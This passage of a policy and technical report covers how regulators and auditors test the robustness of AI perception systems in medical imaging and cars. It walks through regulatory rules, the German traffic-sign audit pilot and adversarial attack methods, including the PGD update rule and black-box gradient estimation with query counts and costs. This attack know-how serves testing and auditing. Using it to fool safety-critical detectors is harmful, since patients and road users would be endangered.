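Manufacturers should explain how their cybersecurity tests address such risks, and the draft names two tests as a minimum. In fuzz testing, the tester feeds the software malformed input, such as a scan file that gives an impossible image size. In penetration testing, the tester tries to break into the system.

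Neither test measures robust accuracy. An adversarial example is normally a valid file, so the software processes it without crashing but gives the wrong result. A penetration test may show that an intruder could reach the scans on a hospital's server, but it doesn't show how the detector would perform on scans the intruder had altered.

The FDA suggests that manufacturers consider strict input checks and adversarial training (training the model on adversarial examples) to counter model evasion. An input check can reject a knee X-ray sent to a lung product, but it is less likely to catch a change of 8/255 per pixel, because the altered image still looks like a lung.

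Adversarial training can lower accuracy on ordinary images, and a manufacturer that uses it should explain how it manages this trade-off. The manufacturer can hardly do so without measuring accuracy both with and without an attack. A reviewer would therefore have good reason to ask which attack and budget it used, although the recommended minimum doesn't include testing under attack.

### What American law makes binding

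Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which Congress added in 2022, sets binding requirements for manufacturers of "cyber devices". These devices contain software, can connect to the internet and have features that could be vulnerable to cybersecurity threats. The Congressional Research Service expects many AI-enabled devices to meet this definition. Manufacturers must maintain processes that provide "reasonable assurance" that the device and related systems are secure. They must also submit a plan for finding and addressing vulnerabilities after sale.

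In February 2026 the FDA issued final guidance on device cybersecurity, part of which deals with these duties. Like the agency's other guidance, it recommends ways to comply with the law but creates no new obligations.

Whether section 524B covers adversarial examples is debatable. A manufacturer could argue that a network's sensitivity to small pixel changes isn't a security problem as long as intruders can't reach the scans. The FDA could reply that its draft lists model evasion as a risk, and that the surrounding recommendations are meant to help manufacturers comply with section 524B. Even then, the manufacturer could still argue under the statute that access controls provide reasonable assurance without any test of the network.

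### Changes after authorisation

The FDA generally expects a new submission when a manufacturer significantly changes an authorised device. The manufacturer can instead submit a predetermined change control plan in advance, describing the intended changes and how it will assess them. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again.

If a plan covers retraining, hospitals can receive the new version before anyone at the FDA reads its robustness results, so the reviewer has to judge the test method in advance. A plan that requires only the same average sensitivity as before could allow a version that does better on most scanners but much worse on one.

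Performance can also change while the software stays the same, for instance when a hospital buys a new scanner or starts to see different patients. The FDA describes plans for monitoring shifts in the input, corrupted data and changes in how people use the device. It generally doesn't require such a plan for 510(k) products, but it may require monitoring for novel devices or make it a condition of premarket approval.

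All manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions. Like the event records of driverless cars, these reports leave many perception errors undiscovered. If the software and the radiologist both miss a nodule, the cancer may be found years later, when nobody connects it with the software. Congress has told the FDA to assess whether it needs more powers to oversee how AI devices perform after sale.

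Products that write text will be even harder to test. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* describes two products, Cognita Chest X-Ray and Aidoc's First Read, which draft chest X-ray reports for a radiologist to review. In 2026, both received the FDA's breakthrough designation, which is meant to ease development and review but doesn't permit sale.

A tester can count the objects a detector misses, but if added noise changes "small nodule" to "possible nodule" in a generated report, someone first has to decide whether that is an error. In August, the FDA (2026) asked for views on how it should evaluate and monitor generative devices. Its discussion paper sets no new requirements.

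### What hospitals and patients can read

The FDA publishes a summary for most devices it authorises. Its draft guidance recommends that this summary explain how the device uses AI, what class of model it contains, where the training and test data came from, how certain its predictions are and how the manufacturer will update it. Manufacturers can leave out trade secrets and confidential commercial information.

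Robustness tests aren't on this list. A manufacturer could still mention them, for example in a model card, an optional short description of a model's characteristics, performance and limitations. But a hospital with an old scanner may learn from the summary how many patients took part in the test and still have to ask the manufacturer how well the software works on noisy images.

Outsiders can't use the summaries to establish how many manufacturers test robustness, because a summary may omit tests that the FDA's reviewers saw in the full submission. Counting the summaries that mention robustness tests would show how often manufacturers disclose them, which is only a lower limit on how often they run them.

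### The European notified body

In the EU, the Medical Device Regulation of 2017 divides devices into four risk classes. Software that provides information for diagnostic decisions belongs to at least the second-lowest class, IIa, and to a higher one if a wrong decision could cause serious harm. A notified body must therefore assess all such software.

The notified body audits the manufacturer's quality management system and examines the technical documentation, which includes the results of software verification and validation. It examines the documentation of every device in the highest class, but generally only a sample in the two middle classes. It can ask for more evidence or further tests if the documentation doesn't convince it.

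The regulation requires software to perform reliably and repeatably in line with its intended use, and it requires manufacturers to address information security. An assessor can use these general duties to ask how a detector performs on noisy scans. The regulation doesn't mention adversarial examples or set noise levels, so two notified bodies could reasonably ask for different tests.

### Article 15 of the AI Act

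The AI Act is more explicit. It classes AI as high-risk if the AI is a medical device that needs a notified body's assessment, or a safety component of such a device. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) examines what this requirement means in law and in machine learning.

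Paragraph 4, on robustness, covers errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its environment. Paragraph 5, on cybersecurity, covers attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter a system's use, outputs or performance. It requires technical solutions to address, where appropriate, threats including data poisoning, model evasion and adversarial examples.

The act thus separates accidental perturbations from deliberate ones. Paragraph 4 applies if a faulty scanner adds noise to an X-ray, and paragraph 5 applies if an intruder adds a similar amount to hide a tumour. Machine-learning researchers would call resistance to either kind robustness, so a manufacturer that reports only "robustness tests" may have covered only one of the two legal duties.

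Nolte and colleagues find that the division also fits badly with other EU law. The Cybersecurity Act defines cybersecurity broadly enough to include accidental causes. Under the AI Act, a certificate issued under the Cybersecurity Act can count as proof that a system meets Article 15's cybersecurity requirements, as far as the certificate covers them. This makes it unclear which of the two definitions applies. One of the AI Act's introductory recitals adds to the confusion by including resistance to attacks under "technical robustness".

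The required level of protection also differs. Systems must be "as resilient as possible" against errors and faults, but only "resilient" against attacks. Nolte and colleagues conclude that the robustness duty is slightly stricter, perhaps because a manufacturer has more control over faults than over attackers, who keep adapting.

This reading depends heavily on three words. Other articles of the act soften both duties by taking the state of the art into account and allowing an acceptable residual risk. The bigger problem for an assessor is probably that neither paragraph specifies an attack, a perturbation budget or a minimum accuracy.

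The manufacturer also chooses the accuracy measure, and that choice can make a product look more robust than it is. Software that finds 45 of 50 nodules and wrongly flags 95 of 950 healthy patients, as in the earlier example, classifies 900 of 1,000 patients correctly, or 90%. If noise makes it miss another 20 nodules and changes nothing else, it still classifies 880 patients correctly, or 88%, but its sensitivity falls from 90% to 50%. A report that gave only overall accuracy would show a loss of two percentage points.

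Technical standards are supposed to settle such questions. Manufacturers that follow a standard the Commission has accepted for this purpose can presume that they comply with the act. The Commission asked the European standards bodies to deliver these standards by April 2025, but Nolte and colleagues expected the work to finish some time in the next few years. Most manufacturers will probably run an adversarial test if the standards prescribe one. If the standards require only a description of the defences, a notified body will have to justify asking for more.

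### When the European duties apply

Article 15 doesn't yet bind manufacturers of medical devices. The Digital Omnibus, which amended the AI Act in July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in listed fields such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety laws, including medical devices.

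Medical device manufacturers may end up with weaker duties. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed treating medical devices like vehicles under the AI Act, so that Article 15 would apply to manufacturers only indirectly, through future device rules. The European Parliament and the member states' governments have to agree before the change can take effect.

The change would spare manufacturers from satisfying two overlapping laws. But the Medical Device Regulation has nothing as specific as Article 15's reference to adversarial examples. Notified bodies would lose their clearest legal basis for asking about them unless the Commission added something similar to the device rules.

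### Requirements compared

In March 2022, China's device regulator, the National Medical Products Administration, published a guideline on reviewing AI medical devices. It lists robustness among the performance characteristics manufacturers should consider, along with false positives, false negatives and repeatability. The guideline is advisory, like the FDA's.

| Regulator and rule | Evidence relevant to robustness | Who runs the tests | Legal force |
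|---|---|---|---|
| FDA, draft guidance on AI devices | Results from several sites, broken down by scanner and patient group; robustness to foreseeable changes where appropriate; fuzz and penetration tests | Manufacturer | Recommendation, still a draft |
| FDA, section 524B | Processes that give reasonable assurance of cybersecurity; a plan for handling vulnerabilities | Manufacturer | Binding for "cyber devices" |
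| EU notified bodies, Medical Device Regulation | Verification and validation of the software; reliable and repeatable performance; information security | Manufacturer, though the notified body can ask for more tests | Binding |
| EU notified bodies, AI Act, Article 15 | Resilience to errors and faults; measures against adversarial examples where appropriate | Manufacturer | Binding for devices from 2 August 2028, unless the law changes |
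| China's National Medical Products Administration, 2022 guideline | Robustness as one of several performance characteristics | Manufacturer or a laboratory it commissions | Advisory |

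## How does an auditor turn a perturbation test into a pass or a fail?

To turn a result such as "79% accuracy in heavy rain" into a pass or a fail, someone has to decide how much accuracy is enough, and vehicle and medical regulators mostly don't set that minimum. In 2022 Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), the car-parts supplier ZF and the test company TÜV Informationstechnik tried the whole procedure on a network that reads traffic signs. The network failed under simulated rain and under a deliberate attack. The auditors had trained the network themselves and did not test a product, so the results don't show how cars on sale would perform. They do show that a verdict depends on many choices, and that a different choice could easily have changed the fail to a pass.

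### The German pilot

In *Towards Auditable AI Systems* (2022), Berghoff, Böddinghaus and colleagues judged that established methods were largely enough to audit risk management and traceability, but that methods for auditing robustness were still being researched. An image network accepts too many possible inputs to test them all. BSI's *AIMobilityAuditPrep* (2022) describes a pilot that aimed to develop requirements, test methods and tools for the risks of AI in cars.

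Alagarswamy, Berghoff and colleagues report on the pilot in *Towards Audit Requirements for AI-Based Systems in Mobility Applications*. The partners extracted what was relevant to AI from existing safety and security standards and added what was missing, ending up with 50 requirements. They state how strongly each one applies at each Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL). The levels run from A, the lowest risk, to D and come from ISO 26262, the standard on the functional safety of road vehicles. A function's level depends on how severe the injuries could be, how often the dangerous situation arises and how well the driver can control it.

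To try out the requirements, the partners compared ten driving functions and chose a traffic-sign assistant, which shows the driver the current signs. They rated its safety relevance as low, and preferred it to lane keeping and road-user detection because it was simpler to build and test. They assumed level A because a system that regulates the car's speed might also use the assistant's output.

The network was a ResNet-18, a widely used 18-layer image classifier, trained on a public collection of German traffic signs in 43 classes. In a car, a detector first finds the sign and passes the cropped image to a classifier. The pilot included only the classifier, so it couldn't show whether a car would miss a sign altogether.

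For each requirement, the auditors followed three steps. They chose the parameters and justified them, described the test procedure, and gave a verdict of "pass" or "fail". The paper works through three requirements:

- Requirement 7 says that performance must stay within the allowed worst-case error. This is the one that the network failed.
- Requirement 30 says that the training, test and evaluation data must be independent of each other. The auditors read the documentation and code, found that the developers had separated the data before training, and gave a pass.
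- Requirement 33 says that someone must explain the model's decisions. The auditors used Grad-CAM, a method that colours the parts of an image with the most influence on the decision, on 60 images of each sign. The colour was concentrated in the centre of the images, and they gave a pass.

The third verdict is the weakest. The images are cropped around the sign, so the sign fills the centre anyway. The auditors had also set no numerical limit on the background's influence. Another auditor could look at the same pictures and disagree.

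### The rain test

Requirement 7 specifies neither a measure of performance nor a worst case. The auditors chose accuracy as the measure, heavy rain as the worst case and "greater than 90%" as the threshold. They reasoned that heavy rain is common in Germany and that 90% is reliable enough for an assistance system, but they stress that these values are only an example.

They then used image-processing software to draw rain onto 2,580 images. The network classified about 79% of them correctly and failed. The half-width of the 95% confidence interval is

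1.96 × √(0.79 × 0.21 / 2,580) ≈ 0.016

or 1.6 percentage points, so the interval runs from about 77.4% to 80.6%. Bad luck in the choice of images can't explain a shortfall of 11 points. The formula does assume that the images are independent. If several of them show the same sign in successive frames of a video, the true interval is wider, though it would have to be about seven times as wide to reach 90%.

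The same network would have passed comfortably with a threshold of 75%, but a threshold of 80% would have made the result too close to call, because 80% lies within the interval. An auditor therefore also has to decide how to treat uncertainty. Under the pilot's rule, 2,323 correct images would have been enough to pass. If the auditors had required the lower end of the interval to exceed 90%, the network would have needed 2,351. Either rule is defensible, but an auditor who picks one after seeing the score can choose whether the network passes.

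An average over all signs can also hide a dangerous weakness. The 2,580 images average exactly 60 for each of the 43 signs, which suggests that the auditors used equal numbers. In that case, a network that misread every image of four signs and got all the others right would score 90.7% and pass, even if one of the four was the stop sign. BSI's *Automated driving as an AI application area* gives the example of an attack that makes a network classify a stop sign as a 100 km/h limit, which is clearly worse than confusing limits of 70 and 80. Separate thresholds for the most important signs would help, but they need more data, because with 60 images of a sign, a measured accuracy of 90% has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points.

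The result also depends on the simulated rain. With lighter rain, the network might have passed without any improvement. "Heavy" is a setting in the software, and Alagarswamy and colleagues say that experts would have to assess whether the strength and structure of the drops are realistic. A streak 20 pixels long is barely noticeable in a full camera image, but it crosses more than half of a sign 32 pixels wide. An auditor could relate the setting to real rain by comparing the artificial images with photographs taken at a known rainfall rate, or could run the test on such photographs instead, which the pilot's procedure allows.

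The paper doesn't report how the network did on the same images without rain. If it got 98% right, the rain lowered accuracy by 19 points, and training on rainy images might solve the problem. If it got 85% right, the rain lowered accuracy by only 6 points, and the network would have failed in dry weather too. The network fails the test either way, but the developer would have to fix different things. The partners had trained the network without any altered copies of the training images, so its poor performance in the rain is not surprising.

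### The attack

The auditors repeated the test using an attack called projected gradient descent (PGD) as the worst case. With a perturbation budget of 0.3, accuracy fell to about 21%, and the network failed again.

PGD changes an image in small steps, each of which makes the network's answer worse. It uses the loss, a number that measures how far the network's output is from the correct label. The gradient of the loss tells the attacker, for every pixel value, whether raising it would increase or reduce the loss. For an L∞ budget, which limits the change to each pixel value, the update rule is

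xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)))

where xₜ is the image after t steps, y the correct label, L the loss and α the size of a step. The attack proceeds as follows:

1. Start from the original image, or from a random point within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss for every pixel value.
3. Raise or lower each value by α, whichever increases the loss.
4. Apply the projection Π, which moves any value that is now more than ε from the original back to the limit, and keeps all values between 0 and 1.
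5. Repeat for a fixed number of steps, and check whether the network now gives the wrong label.

Suppose a pixel has a value of 0.50, the budget is 0.03 and the step size is 0.01. If the gradient stays positive, the pixel moves to 0.51, 0.52 and 0.53. A fourth step would take it to 0.54, but the projection returns it to 0.53. The method is called projected gradient descent, although the attacker increases the loss, because it reverses the method developers use to reduce the loss in training. An auditor needs white-box access to compute the gradient, and without it has to search for failures by other means.

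The budget of 0.3 means little without a distance measure and a pixel scale, and the paper states neither. If it is an L∞ budget on a scale from 0 to 1, the attacker can shift every pixel value by 76 of 255 levels. That is nearly ten times the common research budget of 8/255, and anybody would see the change, though the sign might still be readable. If it is an L2 budget, which limits the combined size of all changes, the attack is far weaker. Spread evenly over the 3,072 values in a 32 by 32 pixel colour image, it would change each value by little more than one level. A score of 21% would be fairly ordinary under the L∞ budget but alarming under the L2 budget.

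The paper also omits the number of steps, so another laboratory couldn't repeat the test from the description. A weak attack makes the network look more robust than it is. Régnier, Girard-Satabin and colleagues point out in *Tests and Audit Requirements* that models with high accuracy can have a robust accuracy of zero. Their report comes from PRISSMA, a French project that worked on the approval of AI-based road transport from 2021 to 2024. If the pilot's budget was the large one, more steps might well have lowered the score below 21%.

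As Régnier and colleagues explain, an attack can only give an upper bound on robustness. In the pilot, the network handles at most about 21% of these images correctly under the chosen budget. A better attack can only lower that figure, so the "fail" would stand. A score of 92% would have been a pass, but a stronger attack might still have brought it below 90%. A mathematical proof that no permitted change alters the label would give a lower bound, but such proofs are much harder to carry out and rely on approximations. Until they become practical for large networks, an auditor who passes a product based on an attack should at least specify the attack, the number of steps and the number of random starts in advance.

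Alagarswamy and colleagues add that PGD changes the digital image, and that attacks on the physical sign are a larger threat and more important to test. An attacker who can alter the pixels inside a car's computer has easier ways to cause a crash.

### Who should set the threshold?

In the pilot, the auditors set the threshold. They say that experts would have to justify it for a real product, and that the right value may depend on the system's level of automation, its operational design domain and its other safeguards. The manufacturer knows the most about these factors, but also has the most to gain from a low threshold.

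The rest of the system can greatly affect the result. Suppose the car photographs each sign five times and uses the majority reading. If the classifier has a 79% chance of reading each image correctly, and errors in different frames are independent, at least three of the five readings will be right 93% of the time. The failed classifier would then be part of a system that passes. But the errors probably aren't independent, because rain continues from one frame to the next and a sticker on the sign appears in all five. Requirement 7 is meant for the entire system, so testing only the classifier could make a product look either better or worse than it is.

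Régnier and colleagues want the acceptable accuracy of an AI component to follow from the safety and security objectives of the function it serves. A classifier that reads speed limits should therefore face a higher threshold in a driverless shuttle than in a car that only displays the limit to a driver, who can notice an error. Setting the threshold is difficult because someone must first define what the component should do. Their requirements give the example of a pedestrian detector, where it may be unclear whether a person in a wheelchair counts as a pedestrian. A developer who left wheelchair users out of the test data could report high accuracy even if the detector failed to recognize them.

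PRISSMA also considered whether a supplier should provide formal proof, objective evidence that the risk is below a specified level at a stated confidence, or merely evidence of sufficient effort. It chose objective evidence. In the rain test, this would favour the stricter rule, which requires the whole confidence interval to lie above the threshold.

PRISSMA's validation protocol tests a model's confidence as well as its accuracy. It covers weather and lighting, common image corruptions, adversarial examples and inputs unlike anything in the training data. As the disturbance gets worse, the model should become less confident. If a sign classifier is right 79% of the time in rain but reports an average confidence of 95%, its confidence is 16 points too high. If an equally accurate classifier reported 79%, the car could slow down or ignore the least certain readings. An auditor could set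 one threshold for accuracy and another for the gap between confidence and accuracy.

#### Hazards and threats

Auditors can use risk analysis to decide more systematically which tests deserve a strict threshold. Carmakers already carry out a hazard analysis for malfunctions under ISO 26262 and a threat analysis for attackers under ISO/SAE 21434. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, 2026) combines the two for camera-based perception in cars at Level 3 and above.

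They start with a shared description of the system, then ask how each of five weaknesses of neural networks could cause harm: lack of robustness, poor generalisation to new situations, slow processing, decisions that nobody can explain, and implausible outputs such as floating pedestrians. They assign an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) for accidents and rate attacks by impact and feasibility.

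One threat they assess is a sticker on a vehicle that makes the network report an empty road. They rate its impact as high, because it could cause a crash, and its feasibility as medium, because the attacker has to get close to the vehicle. The overall risk is high, and they recommend adversarial training and work on physical robustness. They rate an attacker's chances of delaying the data between perception and planning as low, and would accept this risk with monitoring.

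The combination is useful because the two halves treat probability differently. If heavy rain falls during 2% of driving time and the classifier then misreads 21% of signs, errors in heavy rain make up about 0.4% of all readings. No such calculation works for the sticker, since the attacker chooses when and where to use it. The pilot applied the same 90% threshold to rain and to PGD, which is hard to justify on either approach. That threshold is strict for an attack that may never happen, but lenient for rain if the car acts on every sign.

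Still, the analysis ends with ratings and goals, and an auditor needs numbers. Pavlitska and colleagues' goal for this weakness is for perception models to be robust against adversarial manipulation, which nobody can test without specifying an attack, a perturbation budget and a pass threshold. They also acknowledge that the ratings are their own judgement, without incident data or a wider panel of experts to support them, so a manufacturer's analysts could rate the sticker's feasibility as low and conclude that no test is necessary.

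#### Which distance?

Even if everyone agreed on a 90% pass mark, they would still need a perturbation budget, which limits how much a test may change an input. Fernández Llorca and colleagues found no scientific consensus on how to measure that budget for autonomous cars. Régnier and colleagues propose using both L0 attacks, which change a few pixels a lot, and L∞ attacks, which change many pixels a little. Using both makes it harder for a network to pass just because its developer prepared it for one type, but it doesn't settle how many pixels a test may change or by how much.

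The three German partners planned a follow-up project, AIMobilityAudit. B2B Cyber Security reported that the project would develop concrete test criteria and recommendations by September 2024. Two years later, its results don't appear to be public. BSI had described the first project as a step towards a Technical Guideline, which would be a natural place to set pass/fail thresholds.

For now, the approval authority is probably the best body to set the pass thresholds. It has no commercial interest in the outcome, and it can apply the same threshold to competing products. The manufacturer should propose a value and explain how it follows from the safety of the whole vehicle, and the authority should fix it before anyone runs the test. Test companies can supply the statistics. TÜV AUSTRIA's audit framework, for example, sets minimum requirements according to risk and uses statistical tests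 on independent data. But the manufacturer normally pays the test company, which is a reason not to let the two of them set the threshold alone.

### What the standards specify

Technical standards could spare authorities some of this work, but those on AI in vehicles mostly describe methods or require justifications. ISO/IEC 24029 describes methods for assessing the robustness of neural networks in general. According to Pavlitska and colleagues, ISO/PAS 8800, on AI and safety in road vehicles, directly addresses weaknesses such as poor robustness and recommends countermeasures, including robustness testing. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, identifies adversarial vulnerability as a problem and requires rigorous justification of safety claims.

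An auditor can use ISO/IEC 24029 to choose a method, ISO/PAS 8800 to argue that a robustness test is good practice, and UL 4600 to reject a threshold that the manufacturer hasn't justified. None of these documents specifies how accurate a system must be in the rain. Pavlitska and colleagues conclude that existing standards don't fully cover the weaknesses of neural networks.

The EU's AI Act will need more specific standards. The draft standard *Artificial intelligence* (prEN 18282) is meant to support the act's cybersecurity requirements, including those on adversarial examples. CEN/CLC/JTC 21, the joint AI committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, put the draft out for comment in May 2026 and plans to publish the standard in January 2027.

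The draft is meant to provide objective criteria for deciding whether a security measure is adequate. It has clauses on identifying the relevant attacks, designing and running the tests, and stating what the attacker knows, which would fill some of the gaps in the pilot's description of PGD. The clause on acceptance criteria is less than a page long, and the standard covers all high-risk AI, from recruitment software to medical devices, so the clause is unlikely to contain a perturbation budget for traffic signs or lung scans. The draft also lets a provider use alternative measures if a technique isn't reasonably attainable and the provider justifies this in its documentation.

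The draft's definition of an adversarial example could also cause arguments because it refers to a "small perturbation" of a typical or expected input. A change of 8/255 per pixel clearly qualifies, but a manufacturer could claim that an L∞ budget of 0.3 or a large printed patch doesn't. The draft defines model evasion more broadly, as an attack that alters a system's correct behaviour on specific inputs, so an assessor could reply that the manufacturer still has to deal with such attacks.

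BSI is working on an even more general framework, the AI Audit and Assurance Assessment Architecture (A5). According to usd's *A5* (2026), a notice from a German security consultancy, BSI published a draft and invited comments until the end of August 2026. The first set of criteria is not specific to any technology or application. The method follows C5, BSI's scheme for auditing cloud services, and the international auditing standard ISAE 3000. Such a scheme can establish whether a company has a process for testing robustness and follows it. To specify the rain setting or the budget, BSI would have to add a module on driving.

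Under a general framework, an audit may confirm only that somebody ran a test. In *Assessing High-Risk Systems*, Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2025) match the AI Act's duties to verification methods. For resistance to attacks, they suggest examining whether the provider conducts adversarial testing to uncover vulnerabilities. The pilot's network, with its 21%, would meet that criterion. They acknowledge that terms such as "sufficient robustness" need interpretation for each use case, so whoever applies the framework again has to set the threshold.

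### When the software changes

A verdict applies only to the version the auditor tested, because a retrained network may fail on different images. Overall accuracy can hide this. If retraining corrects errors on 60 images of speed-limit signs but introduces errors on 60 images of stop signs, the network's score stays the same.

Even if the network stays the same, a new camera or a different way of shrinking images can change the result. A new confidence threshold can too, as it did for YOLO11s. An auditor should therefore record the settings and processing steps along with the network version, so that an authority can tell whether an update affects the verdict.

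Retesting in the rain takes fairly little work because the auditor can reuse the same images. Reusing them also makes small changes easier to detect. Suppose the new version misreads 100 images that the old one got right, and gets 60 right that the old one misread. Its accuracy has fallen by only 1.6 points, and the confidence intervals of the two scores overlap. But if both versions were equally good, a split this uneven among the 160 images whose results changed would occur only about once in 500 tests.

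The auditor can't reuse the PGD images in the same way. The attack computed them from the old version's gradients, so the new version may pass on them and still fail on images computed from its own gradients. Each update therefore requires a new attack and renewed access to the weights, which a one-off inspection before approval doesn't provide.

A test set loses its value once the developer knows it, so Régnier and colleagues suggest updating test data regularly. They also want an independent party to be able to repeat an evaluation with the same data and get the same result. An auditor can do both by keeping one fixed set for comparing versions and adding new, secret images for each verdict.

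PRISSMA's requirements also cover suppliers who refuse to open their development process. A supplier that doesn't want the vehicle or subsystem maker to audit it can turn to an accredited third party, which passes on the evidence. If the supplier refuses that too, its component can't go into the vehicle. PRISSMA's rules aren't law, but this one would give an authority a way to insist on access after an update.

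The rules on updates are moving in this direction. The draft prEN 18282 has a clause on which events in a system's life trigger new tests, and Buscemi and colleagues read the AI Act as requiring continuous monitoring rather than a single certification. In eMove360, Richard Goebelt of the German TÜV association warns that supervisors can't see the actual risk without access to real-time data and software changes. He wants EU-wide rules on vehicle data and independent tests throughout a vehicle's life. The association's members would earn money from those tests, but he is right that an authority can't order a retest after an update it doesn't know about.

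## How does an auditor search for failures without seeing inside the model?

The PGD attack in the German pilot needed the network's gradients, which manufacturers rarely give to outsiders. An auditor who can only submit images and read the output can still search for failures. Researchers using this approach have hidden objects from some detectors in more than three quarters of test images. But each attempt uses a query, which is one run of the product on one input. If the search finds no failures, the auditor can't tell whether there were none to find or the search was too short.

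Auditors have four main methods:

- They can vary natural conditions, such as fog, brightness or a pedestrian's pose.
- They can compute an attack on a surrogate model and try it on the product, which researchers call transfer.
- In a score-based search, they use the product's confidence scores to estimate the gradient.
- In a decision-based search, they use only the final label.

### Varying the weather and the scene

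In a simulator, the auditor can keep a street scene fixed and change one condition at a time. *ALLUDE* (2026), a system for testing attacks in simulated scenes, offers nine settings: clear skies at noon, dusk and night, and three intensities each of rain and fog.

A complete grid of conditions quickly becomes large. Five levels each of fog, brightness, distance, walking direction and clothing colour make 5⁵, or 3,125, scenes. To save queries, the auditor can start with a coarse grid and then test more finely where the detector was least confident. If its confidence in a pedestrian is 0.9 in light fog and 0.5 in medium fog, and the product discards detections with confidence below 0.4, the first failure probably lies just beyond medium fog. The auditor can then check whether that fog density falls within the operational design domain.

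Photographs of real weather avoid doubts about the simulation, but the auditor can't adjust the fog in them. In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five detectors on clear daytime scenes and tested them in fog, rain, snow and darkness. Performance fell most at night, by up to 62.9%.

That figure probably overstates the problem for products, whose developers would normally include night scenes in the training data. The clear and bad-weather images also came from different collections, so different cameras and streets may explain part of the drop. Some single-class results are based on very few objects. The night images contain only 22 trucks, so missing one more lowers recall by 4.5 percentage points.

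The auditor also needs to know whether the product changes its settings with the weather. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) examines whether a separate confidence threshold for each weather condition can recover objects that a detector would otherwise miss, in exchange for more false detections. If a car does this, the auditor has to use its fog threshold when testing it in fog.

### Attacking a surrogate

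A transfer attack needs only one query per image, because the auditor computes the changes to each image on the surrogate and submits only the finished image to the product. At 30 images a second, 1,000 images take about half a minute.

Transfer can work very well between similar detectors. In *Distortion-Aware Adversarial Attacks on Bounding Boxes of Object Detectors* (2024), images computed against YOLOv8x, a large detector, reduced the mAP of its smaller relative YOLOv8s from 33.26 to 2.93, and that of Swin-T, which has a different architecture, from 32.47 to 8.57. All three models had the same public training images, so a carmaker's detector, trained on private data, may share fewer weaknesses with the surrogate.

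In older tests, attacks transferred much less successfully between models. Liang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Parallel Rectangle Flip Attack*, tried three attacks computed on the detector Faster R-CNN. The attacks cut Faster R-CNN's mAP from 0.51 to 0.05 or less, but YOLOv3's fell only from 0.45 to between 0.40 and 0.43. An auditor who tested YOLOv3 with these images alone would have thought it quite robust.

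To interpret such a result, the auditor should also report how the surrogate performed on the same images. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Detection Transformers* (2024) defines a transfer rate using the average precision of both models on the same adversarial images. If the images fool neither model, the attack was weak. If they fool only the surrogate, the attack didn't transfer, and one built on a different surrogate might work better.

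It isn't clear how to choose that surrogate. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) found that attacks built on image classifiers hardened by adversarial training transfer better than attacks built on ordinary classifiers. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) compared hardened classifiers with each other and found no clear link between a surrogate's robustness and the success of its attacks. Both findings can be true, since some hardening may help while more adds little. But the second paper compared only about ten models, too few to rule out a moderate link. An auditor would do best to use several surrogates, including at least one hardened model.

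### Estimating the gradient from scores

If the product reports confidence scores, the auditor can attack it directly. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, estimated the gradient by making small random changes to the image and observing how the scores responded. The estimate is

g ≈ (1/(2σn)) Σ [L(x + σuᵢ) − L(x − σuᵢ)] uᵢ

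where the sum runs from i = 1 to n, and

- x is the current image, written as a list of pixel values;
- L is the loss, which the auditor calculates from the scores and which rises as the product does worse, such as 1 minus its confidence in a pedestrian;
- uᵢ is a random direction, a list with one number for every pixel value, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1;
- σ is a small number that sets how far the auditor moves the image in that direction;
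- n is the number of directions, each of which needs a pair of queries;
- g is the estimated gradient, with one number for every pixel value.

Suppose an image has only two pixels and its true gradient, which the auditor can't see, is (3, −1). For u₁ = (1.2, −0.5), the difference in loss divided by 2σ is about 3 × 1.2 + 1 × 0.5 = 4.1, so the pair contributes 4.1 × (1.2, −0.5) = (4.92, −2.05). For u₂ = (−0.3, 0.9), the same calculation gives −1.8 and a contribution of (0.54, −1.62). The average is (2.73, −1.84), which has the same signs as the true gradient. PGD uses only the signs, so the errors in size don't affect its step.

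A colour image of 640 by 640 pixels has about 1.2 million values. With 50 random directions, the estimated sign is right for only slightly more than half of the values. The attack still makes progress because these small advantages add up over so many values, but it needs many steps.

With 50 pairs, each step takes 100 queries, so 100 steps take 10,000. At 30 frames a second, those queries take about 5.6 minutes per image. For 1,000 images, the auditor needs 10 million queries, which take about 93 hours. An audit could include a four-day run, but the auditor would have to repeat it for every perturbation budget and software version. If the product runs in the cloud, the queries may also cost money. Ilyas and colleagues cite a price of $2.40 per 1,000 queries for one commercial service. At that price, 10 million queries would cost $24,000.

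These assumptions are realistic for a classifier. Ilyas and colleagues attacked one that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. With an L∞ budget of 0.05, they made it report a chosen wrong class on 99.2% of images, using a median of 11,550 queries. However, *NATTACK* (2019) reports that the method's performance varied between networks, probably because the estimate becomes unstable when a network's output changes abruptly.

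Rounding can also defeat a search that relies on small differences between scores. If two scores are 0.8213 and 0.8209 but the product displays both as 0.82, the auditor can't see the difference. *Output Randomization* (2021) proposes randomising a model's output as a defence, which hides small differences in a similar way. When an auditor fails to find an attack on such a product, the reason may be how it displays scores more than how robust the detector is, so it helps to ask the manufacturer for the exact scores.

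Some score-based attacks don't estimate a gradient. Square Attack, for example, changes a randomly placed square of the image, keeps the change if the score gets worse, and tries another square.

### Using only the label

Many products don't show a score. A scan viewer may mark a patient only as "nodule" or "no nodule", and a tester on a track sees only whether the car brakes. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025) explains why this makes searching difficult. The label normally changes only at the decision boundary, where the model switches from one answer to another, so small changes to an input away from that boundary give the auditor no information.

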